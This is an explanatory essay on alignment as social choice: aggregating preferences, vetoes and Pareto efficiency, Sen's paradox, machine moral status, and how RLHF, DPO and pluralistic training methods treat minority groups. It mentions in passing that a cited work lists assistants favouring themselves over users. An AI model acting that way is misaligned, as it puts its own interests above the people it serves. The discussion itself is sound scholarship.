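In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to aligning AI with preferences, whether one person's or many people's combined. Preferences can be incomplete, change over time or reflect oppressive customs, and they come from values and reasons that a utility number leaves out. They propose aligning each AI system with standards for its role, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help one person without harming others.

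Their example of a non-utilitarian rule concerns copyrighted stories. Most users might enjoy a language model that could reproduce them, so adding up preferences would favour building it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, which they connect with Scanlon's theory. The veto depends on the holders' claim to their work, so they don't have to show that they care about it more than all the readers combined.

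The proposal leaves open how demanding a fair agreement must be. It may be enough for everyone to gain from a fair starting point, as in Gauthier's theory, or the standards may have to be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody can reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the stronger requirement. A person with nothing to offer could again end up with nothing under the weaker one.

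Ana and Ben may also fail to agree. The paper's first answer is that a machine could follow standards they *would* agree on. This avoids the work of negotiating but again relies on somebody to imagine the negotiation correctly. The paper's other answer is that disagreement often does little damage, because people can use separate machines. That would suit Ana and Ben if they could afford two robots, but it would not help Critch's two nations, because their separate machines are the danger that an agreement is meant to prevent.

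### The fanatic and the heretic

Sometimes people disagree because one of them wants another to suffer. Thomas Cederborg has used such a case to criticise a proposed safeguard for an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. The safeguard permits only actions that are Pareto improvements on a world without the AI. It is meant to stop a majority from directing the AI against individuals. In effect, it makes a world without the AI everybody's disagreement point.

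Cederborg imagines a person who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. An AI that failed in this duty would be unethical, and this person would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. A second person is a heretic who strongly objects to being punished. Some invented utilities show what follows:

| Outcome | Fanatic | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the AI | 0 | 0 |
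| The AI punishes the heretic | 5 | −100 |
| The AI leaves the heretic alone | −10 | 8 |

Each kind of AI leaves somebody worse off than no AI would. A lottery between the two doesn't help, because the fanatic would accept it only if the chance of punishment were at least two thirds, and the heretic only if it were no more than about 7 per cent. So there is no Pareto improvement, and the safeguard prohibits the AI however much it might help everyone else. Cederborg points out that two such people among billions would be enough to block it.

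All three outcomes are nevertheless Pareto-efficient. Requiring only efficiency therefore doesn't protect the heretic, because a designer could still build the AI that punishes the heretic, just as a robot's designer could choose P. Requiring Pareto improvements would give the fanatic a veto and leave the designer unable to build anything.

Perhaps the fanatic could be compensated. A critic of Cederborg's argument suggested a case with nine heretics, one fanatic and an AI that can make twenty cakes. The fanatic loses a point for each cake that goes to a heretic and gains a point for each cake of his own. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he is 2 points better off and they are each 1 point better off, so everybody gains without any punishment. But if the fanatic had not minded the heretics having cake, all ten could have had two each, so his hostility gets him nine extra cakes.

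Cederborg replies that no offer would make his fanatic accept an AI that leaves heretics unpunished. Some people think that one sufficiently bad act makes somebody unethical whatever good they do later, just as a murderer remains a murderer. Heretics would go unpunished in a world without the AI too, but the fanatic objects to an unethical AI taking charge. The AI couldn't escape this objection by building successors that are unable to punish anyone, because the fanatic would see that as another way of shirking its duty.

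The case depends on some people being this inflexible. If the numbers were less extreme, both sides might accept a small risk of punishment in return for what the AI offered. The critic estimated a 20 per cent chance that such people would leave no Pareto improvements. But the safeguard requires everybody to agree, so evidence that most fanatics would compromise isn't enough to defend it.

### Discounting hostile wishes

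Although Harsanyi's theorem makes social welfare a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, he argued in 1977 that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count towards it. Utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and he thought that goodwill towards one person could not require helping them to hurt another. The person with the hostile wish remains a member of the moral community, and their other wishes still count.

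If we don't count the fanatic's wish to see heretics punished, or his objection to an AI that doesn't punish them, his remaining wishes give him no reason to oppose such an AI, and he may even gain from it. An AI that leaves the heretic alone can then be an improvement for everybody, judged by the wishes that count.

Antisocial wishes are hard to identify. Cederborg's fanatic thinks punishment is a duty, and he needn't enjoy anyone's pain. His attitude resembles the ordinary conviction that a witness who fails to report a serious crime has done wrong. If we discount his wish as antisocial, we judge his moral view to be mistaken. That judgment may well be right, but it isn't neutral between people's values.

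The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a rule that does not judge a wish by its motive. It counts *personal* preferences, which are about what one has oneself, but not *external* preferences, which are about what other people have. He argued that counting external preferences gives some people's interests extra weight. The rule excludes the fanatic's wish about the heretic, but it also excludes kind wishes. If Ana cares about Ben's garden enough to prefer Q to P, we would have to ignore that concern, and P would again count as her favourite.

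### Asking what people would want on reflection

Another approach counts every party's wishes but corrects them first. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. A fanatic who hates heretics because of a factual mistake might stop hating them once it was corrected.

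Some fanatics probably would change their minds, but Cederborg answers that *all* of them would have to. He also thinks this kind of conviction could be unusually stable, because the fanatic goes straight from the failure to punish to condemning the AI, without a long chain of reasoning in which he might find an error. Removing the conviction anyway might require rewriting the fanatic's values in a way he would find horrifying.

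Extrapolating the fanatic's wishes might leave him a fanatic if the process corrects only his facts and reasoning. If it can also replace his deepest values, everybody else may find the result agreeable, but it is doubtful whether the machine is still acting on his wishes. The designer also has to choose the process before knowing what it will produce.

A follower of Scanlon can justify overruling the fanatic without assuming that his wishes would change. The heretic has an overwhelming objection to a principle that permits punishing him, while the fanatic's objection to sparing him is that someone else is not suffering. It is hard to see how the fanatic could reasonably reject a principle that spares the heretic. This seems a better reason to overrule him than a prediction about what he would want after reflection. On this view, not everybody gets a veto, and people will disagree about who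 should have one.

### Rights and the Pareto principle

So far, the Pareto principle has either been too permissive or given too many people a veto. Sen showed in 1970 that it can also conflict with even a little personal liberty. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude reads it, a lewd person reads it, or nobody does.

The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would most like the prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than see it go to waste. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

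- Prude: nobody reads it, the prude reads it, the lewd person reads it.
- Lewd person: the prude reads it, the lewd person reads it, nobody reads it.

Suppose that each person may decide whether he reads a book himself.

1. If the choice is between the prude reading it and nobody reading it, the prude should decide. So "nobody" ranks above "the prude".
2. If the choice is between the lewd person reading it and nobody reading it, the lewd person should decide. So "the lewd person" ranks above "nobody".
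3. Both of them prefer the prude to read it rather than the lewd person. By the Pareto principle, "the prude" ranks above "the lewd person".

These rankings form a cycle, so whichever option we choose, another ranks above it. Sen's theorem generalises the example. If a rule must work for every combination of preferences and never produce such a cycle, it can't both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide one personal matter. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result doesn't need the independence condition.

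If both people exercise their rights, the lewd person reads the book and the prude doesn't. That outcome is inefficient because both would prefer the prude to read it instead. It is almost the opposite of P, because each person controls his own reading but the result is inefficient.

One reply is that the prude could promise to read the book if the lewd person promises not to, and both would be happier. Sen doubted that this deal settles the matter. Enforcing it would mean checking what people read in private, and a person who prefers a certain result may still not think it right to bargain over somebody else's reading. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected Sen's framing of the problem. He treated rights as limits on what society may choose, so that people first exercise their rights and society then ranks only the remaining options. This removes the cycle, but it also means giving up the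 Pareto principle whenever exercising rights has already ruled out the outcome everybody prefers.

Sen concluded that unanimity is less compelling when it depends on people's wishes about one another's private lives. Dworkin's distinction leads to the same conclusion. If we count only what each person wants for himself, the prude doesn't read the book and the lewd person does, although both would prefer the reverse. Setting wishes aside as Harsanyi and Dworkin do can therefore lead to outcomes that everyone involved would like to change. So efficiency may be too much to require of a machine with several owners if it is judged by everything they want.

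### Whether the machine is a party

Nobody has yet asked what the robot wants. If a party is anyone whose wishes have a claim, and the robot has wishes, then the robot might be a party along with Ana and Ben.

Adding a party can change which policies are efficient. If the robot liked changing jobs every half hour most, even T would be efficient for the three of them, since any other policy would be worse for the robot. Every policy that looked like a sensible compromise between the owners would then ignore one party, the robot.

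Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if an AI system merits moral consideration, aligning it without mistreating it would be difficult. Saad (2024) summarises the argument as ten challenges in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. To justify aligning such a system, its makers would have to show that they had not wrongfully created or destroyed it, made it suffer, deceived it, brainwashed it, spied on it, exploited it, confined it, stunted its development or denied it a political voice. They would also have to show that they had not overlooked any other pressing objection.

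Many of these objections apply to ordinary methods of making a machine safe. Developers might test a robot by deceiving it about its situation, watch everything it does, keep it inside one house and retrain it if it starts to want something else. None of this raises a moral problem if the robot is like a lawnmower. If it is more like a person, training it to want only what Ana and Ben want looks like brainwashing, even though the training removes any conflict with its owners and the robot might sincerely report that it has no complaints.

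The simplest solution is to avoid creating systems that merit moral consideration, but Bradley and Saad think this may be unrealistic and may not last. They tentatively suggest banning the riskiest designs, funding research into AI consciousness and well-being, taxing systems that show signs of moral status, and extending legal protection to systems that have it.

Gabriel and Keeling take the opposing view about the assistants they discuss. They assume that these systems have no moral standing, and they see nothing morally wrong with a user making an assistant act against its own goals if nobody else is harmed. Their list includes assistants that favour themselves over users, but not users who favour themselves over the assistant.

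There is also a practical reason to leave out machines' wishes, which is that manufacturers can choose what a machine wants, as they can't with Ben. Suppose Ana orders a robot that loves workshops and whose utilities for P, Q, R, S and T are 10, 5, 3, 0 and 0. On the scales in the table, adding these to the owners' utilities gives totals of 20 for P and 19 for Q. Counting the robot's utilities has made P the best policy, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind. Somebody who could make a thousand copies of the robot could overwhelm the owners' wishes.

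This is a good reason not to add a machine's preferences to everybody else's, but it doesn't show that the machine has no claims. A robot might have a claim not to suffer without having any claim to decide between the workshop and the garden. Bradley and Saad's ten challenges are mostly about how machines are treated. Only the last is directly about having a say, and it would be the hardest to meet without giving manufacturers extra votes.

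People might also have reason to give machines some influence even if machines have no moral status. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* mentions a proposal to let AI systems have some control over their own values to encourage cooperation. That would be a bargain, not a recognition of the machines' claims, so it would protect them only while people had something to gain from their cooperation.

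## What happens when AI models are trained on many people's preferences

The designer of Ana and Ben's robot can look up their utilities in a table. A company that trains a language model usually has only many judgments about which of two responses is better. The people who gave them disagree, and there is often no record of who gave which judgment. Whether the model neglects some of these people depends on how training uses their judgments.

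### One score for everybody

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A program called a reward model gives each response a score $r$, which is meant to predict people's choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person picks $a$ over $b$ is $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so equal scores mean an even chance. The trainers choose the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its original behaviour. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the scores as belonging to a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's choices at once.

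Suppose the robot's manufacturer does this with a hundred households. Ninety restore furniture and have Ana's utilities, and ten grow vegetables and have Ben's. Every household compares every pair of policies and always picks the one it prefers. P wins 90 per cent of its comparisons, Q wins 72.5 per cent, and the other policies win less often. Because each pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the policies in the same order as their win rates. P gets the highest score, so a robot that maximises the score runs P.

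The gardeners could not have changed this result, whatever they answered. Even if they had all ranked Q first and P last, P would have won 90 per cent and Q only 77.5 per cent. The robot does what it would have done if the manufacturer had never asked them. In real training, the gardeners' answers would have a small effect, because they narrow the gaps between the scores and the penalty for drifting leaves some probability on lower-scoring responses.

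Q gets the top score only when gardeners make up more than a third of the households. If the points on the table's scales were simply added up, more than a sixth would be enough. The thresholds differ because each person gives one answer, whether they are a restorer who would lose one point under Q or a gardener who would gain five.

### What anonymous answers leave out

People don't always choose consistently, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes they are more consistent when they care more. Inconsistency in a person's answers therefore carries some information about how strong their preferences are, but pooling many people's answers can destroy that information.

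Suppose three quarters of the households are restorers and everybody compares P with Q. A restorer, who prefers P by 1 point, picks it 73 per cent of the time. A gardener, who prefers Q by 5 points, picks P less than 1 per cent of the time. Overall, P wins about 55 per cent of the comparisons. It would also win about 55 per cent if every household preferred P by 0.2 points. Q has the higher average utility in the first population and P in the second, but the manufacturer cannot tell the two populations apart from their anonymous answers, however many it collects.

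Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the general result that if there are at least two types of user, nobody can reliably use anonymous comparisons to learn how responses rank by average reward. They also study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With enough data, DPO orders responses by their *Borda count* (the win rate in the robot example), which is the probability that a random user prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

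The Borda count depends on which alternatives people happened to see. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third response's share of the responses in the data from 2 to 4 per cent switches DPO's preference between the other two, although nobody's wishes have changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also estimates rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136.

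Another example concerns summaries. One type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average score, but DPO selects medium ones. The paper calls this "mediocrity promotion" and counts it as a defect. But on these scales, the medium summary is the only one with some value for everybody, so maximin would choose it too. DPO doesn't account for the worst-off user, as the robot example shows, but failing to maximize the average isn't always bad for the people whom an average would neglect.

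Shirali and colleagues nevertheless argue for the average. Comparisons show the differences between a person's rewards but not their zero point. Moving the zero point can change how maximin and the Nash product rank outcomes, but not how a weighted sum does. They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant, is the only combination that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the comparisons.

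That is a good reason not to apply maximin to raw reward scores. It doesn't rule out maximin if the trainers can justify a zero point in some other way, for example by measuring each group's gain over the untrained model. The theorem also doesn't require equal weights, so a weight of zero for the gardeners satisfies it too. The paper adds equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

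The unit comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption that anyone choosing between two responses one point apart has a 73 per cent chance of picking the higher-scoring one. This resembles Edgeworth's proposal to count the smallest noticeable difference equally for everyone. A decisive person therefore has more influence on the average than a hesitant one, even if both care equally.

More information about the annotators helps. If the same person answers two questions, trainers can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct DPO. If every type answers every question, trainers can recover the best policy for the average. But with more than three types, any direct method of the kind the paper studies must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The remaining answers are enough in principle, because the odds that all the types agree on $a$ rather than $b$ depend on the sum of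 their preferences, but the method wastes most of the data when disagreement is common. The alternative, training a reward model for each type and averaging them, takes more computing and storage.

### When training overrides a unanimous preference

A policy that maximises the Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher win rate against any mixture of alternatives. But this guarantee assumes that the reward model can give each response whatever score fits best. It can fail in practice, because a practical model has to compute scores from features of the responses.

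Suppose the manufacturer scores four schedules by a weighted sum of two features, workshop hours and tidiness:

| Schedule | Workshop hours | Tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

Eighty per cent of users gain a point from each workshop hour, and the rest lose a point. Everybody gains a point from each unit of tidiness. If all users compare every pair of schedules and always pick the one they prefer, the reward that best fits their choices is about $0.84$ for each workshop hour and $-0.40$ for each unit of tidiness. Schedule 2 therefore scores higher than schedule 3, although every user prefers schedule 3.

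This happens because schedules 2 and 4 both beat schedule 1 by 80 per cent, even though schedule 4 has three times as many workshop hours as schedule 2. The model would predict a bigger win for schedule 4 unless tidiness had a negative weight, since tidiness is the only other feature.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when rewards must be linear in the features, Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of similar methods can violate Pareto efficiency, even in its weak form. It also constructs other rules that avoid this failure. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) examine how methods that fit a reward by minimising a loss could satisfy requirements like Pareto efficiency.

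So a trained model can't claim even the modest merit of P. It may neglect a minority and also make choices that nobody wants.

### Distortion

No method can always find the policy with the highest average utility, so Gölz and colleagues ask how far short a method can fall. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users' average utility might be only half of the best achievable.

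Their model puts every user's utilities between 0 and 1, and a number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the response they prefer. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

on some populations. At $\beta = 5$, somebody who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one more than 99 per cent of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. Higher reliability makes the bound worse because nearly consistent answers say little about how much people care.

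Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) matches this bound. It looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in head-to-head comparisons averaged over users. RLHF can do worse, with distortion of at least about $\beta$ in the simplest setting and potentially exponential in $\beta$ once the model has to stay close to its original behaviour. If the trainers choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion has no bound that depends only on $\beta$.

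A better bound on the average doesn't mean better treatment of minorities. Here is what each method selects for the robot if people always choose the policy they prefer and no penalty applies for drifting:

| Share of gardeners | RLHF | NLHF | Highest average on the table's scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | P | P | P |
| 25% | P | P | Q |
| 40% | Q | P | Q |

NLHF runs P as long as the restorers have a majority, because P then beats every alternative head to head. When the gardeners are 40 per cent of the households, they get 5 points from RLHF and nothing from NLHF, even though NLHF has the better guarantee. Even a method with no distortion would run P if the gardeners were fewer than a sixth of the population. Gölz and colleagues present high average utility as a minimal requirement, and the table shows that a method can meet it while giving the gardeners nothing.

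### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to correct the neglect. It proves a lower bound on how far a model trained on a single reward falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's share of the population falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

The first experiment used film reviews and GPT-2, a small language model that was already old. Eighty per cent of the preference data favoured positive reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. The single-reward model wrote positive reviews but neglected brevity. The groups were constructed so that the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so the model resembled a robot that parks on Ben's seedlings when Ana doesn't mind where it parks. Writing short positive reviews should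 have served the minority with very little loss to the majority.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, and had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different written preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy for that group fell to 49 per cent when the first group was twice as large, and to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large.

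Max-min training first sorts users into groups by repeatedly assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the models. Each step of the language model's training then aims to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. *MPO* (2025) relates this maximin criterion to a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that make the highest attainable total as low as possible. In the robot example, those weights give Ben three fifths of the total weight and lead to the (6.6, 6.6) lottery.

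GPT-4 also judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B. Each cell gives the percentage for the larger group, then the smaller (at 1:1 they are the same size):

| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1, 45.1 | 56.0, 52.0 | 57.5, 60.0 |
| Second | 54.0, 46.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 54.5, 56.0 |
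| Third | 56.0, 45.0 | 55.9, 52.6 | 57.8, 55.6 |

At a ratio of ten to one, the smaller group would have been better off with the model before this training. Compared with that ten-to-one result, max-min training raised the smaller group's figure by 10 to 15 points, and the larger group lost nothing. But the users in the max-min experiment appear to have been evenly split, so the 1:1 column is a fairer comparison, and there the second group gains only 2 to 8 points. The test also used only 50 prompts, so the smallest differences are hard to trust.

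Max-min training also has the zero-point problem. If one group's reward model happens to give lower scores throughout, training can focus entirely on that group even when the group is doing well.

### Learning several policies

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses Pareto efficiency to produce a set of options instead of one policy for everybody. Its method, POPL, starts with many candidate policies or reward functions and puts the recorded comparisons in a random order. It keeps the candidates that fit the first comparison, then those among them that fit the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that no remaining candidate fits. It then repeats the process with new orders and slightly altered candidates. This is a serial dictatorship with comparisons in place of people.

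They prove that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the whole set of comparisons. For Ana and Ben, the menu should therefore contain both P and S. This is a sensible use of the criterion, because including P as one option does no harm. Somebody still has to choose from the menu. A few answers from a new user are enough to find the policy that suits that user, but if one policy must serve everyone, the menu doesn't determine which one to use.

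In a simple grid world, half of the simulated users wanted an agent to reach its goal through the top door and half through the bottom one. POPL found a policy for each group without labels showing which users belonged to which group. A baseline that trained a collection of policies in the ordinary way found only one group's door. POPL also tended to find better compromises in simulated robot tasks where one group wanted speed and the other slow, safe movements.

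The language-model test used comparisons in which annotators had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, but the training data did not show which. Ordinary training on the combined data produced a reward model that scored a harmful answer higher on 25.1 per cent of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get around safety training. POPL reduced this to 17.6 per cent, while accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2 to 66.1 per cent. A cautious version of POPL, which scored each response near the bottom of its range across the reward functions, reduced the harmful share to 15.0 per cent, with helpfulness accuracy of 65.7 per cent. A competing method did better than the cautious version on both measures, with a harmful share of 13.4 per cent and accuracy of 66.2 per cent.

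Alamdari and colleagues propose *quantile fairness*, which chooses a single policy without comparing the parties' reward scales. It scores a policy for each party by the share of all possible policies that the party likes less, then chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. They measure these shares by volume, as in their veto rule.

If we count all lotteries over the robot's five policies equally, the rule selects a mixture of Q and R worth about 7.4 to Ana and 6.1 to Ben. Each of them prefers it to about 83 per cent of lotteries. P scores 100 per cent for Ana and zero for Ben, so adding a small chance of Q to P is always an improvement by this rule. Compared with P, the selected mixture gives Ben 6.1 more points and Ana 2.6 fewer. Changing the zero point or unit of either person's scale doesn't change which mixture the rule selects.

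The rule is still sensitive to bad options. If the robot could also pour concrete over the garden, Ben would prefer P to about 64 per cent of lotteries, though he would get nothing more from P than before. Volumes are also hard to compute, although randomised approximations exist. Applying the rule requires knowing each party's preferences, which anonymous answers don't provide.

### Serving each group separately

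More recent work often avoids the conflict by letting a model respond differently to different people. This can help, but it doesn't automatically protect a minority. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that several personalised reward models predicted common preferences much better than rare ones, because common preferences still dominated the training.

The method trains a reward model on everyone's preferences, makes a specialised copy for each minority group, and then trains a single model to imitate whichever specialist fits the user. It needs group labels during training but not afterwards. The criterion is a Pareto improvement in the model's accuracy across the groups.

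They tested it on two sets of preference data. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15 per cent of users with the least common preferences. In DSP, they assigned users to five preference types, three of them held by 5 per cent each. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly:

| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
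| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Personalised, used as PAFO's starting point | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Extra weight on minority data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

PAFO improved on its starting point for both groups in both datasets. Compared with the ordinary model, the minority gained 18 points in one dataset and 43 in the other, but the majority in DSP lost 0.04 points. The claim that both groups gained therefore holds for only one dataset, though the loss is too small to matter in practice. More importantly, the DSP minority result is an average over three minorities, so it could rise even if one of them lost.

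Zhao and colleagues also call Pareto efficiency "Pareto fairness". By that definition, a model that predicted the majority's preferences as well as possible and failed everyone else could count as fair. The minority gains came from the specialists and from comparing the result with a baseline, not from Pareto efficiency.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) applies the distortion test to each group. Its method, GLHF, keeps a lottery over responses for every group and gives each user a mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, even if the groups overlap. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the limit on drifting allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

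They tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, dividing the people into six overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, expertise and working from home. The distortion of the group that did worst, averaged over many runs, was 1.28 for NLHF and 1.08 for GLHF. The worst-served group therefore got roughly 78 per cent of what its own best lottery would have given it under NLHF, and about 93 per cent under GLHF. GLHF also had the lowest estimated distortion in all six groups, so the gain didn't come at another group's expense.

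Serving the coffees at random, with no training, gave 1.12. Learning from everybody's pooled preferences raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random serving would have. This is some of the better evidence that the neglect happens with real people's preferences.

The method requires each user's groups as input when it responds, and trainers have to specify the groups in advance. It also works only where people can receive different things. One user's coffee doesn't have to affect anyone else's, but Ana and Ben have to share the robot's time.

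### Real and invented disagreement

In many of these experiments, researchers create the disagreement they measure. For example, GPT-4 may play a user who likes short answers by following a written description, so the researchers already know which group that user belongs to. Finding two distinct clusters in such data doesn't show that a method would find the minorities in a real population, where people may belong to several groups or agree on one subject and not another.

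Relabelled data has a similar weakness. Human annotators made the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but these reflect two sets of instructions more than two groups with opposing interests, since the same person could judge both. If a method balances the two aims, we can't infer how people who hold only one of them would regard the compromise.

The coffee ratings came from real people with different tastes, but Brodkey and colleagues generated the comparisons from those ratings and chose some groups because their preferences differed from the average. They also treated the rescaled ratings as comparable utilities, so a person who uses the whole scale counts for more than one who rates everything in the middle. The stakes are also low with coffee. People who disagree about religion or politics may object to what a model tells others, as Cederborg's fanatic does, in which case giving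 each group its own answers would not satisfy them.

Simulations are still good for finding faults in a method, because the researchers know what each group wants. If a method neglects a simulated minority whose wishes are simple, consistent and correctly labelled, there is little reason to trust it with a real minority. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence of how the method will treat real groups. A trainer with real data could at least run the test Ben would have run on the robot, by reversing one group's answers, retraining the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes.
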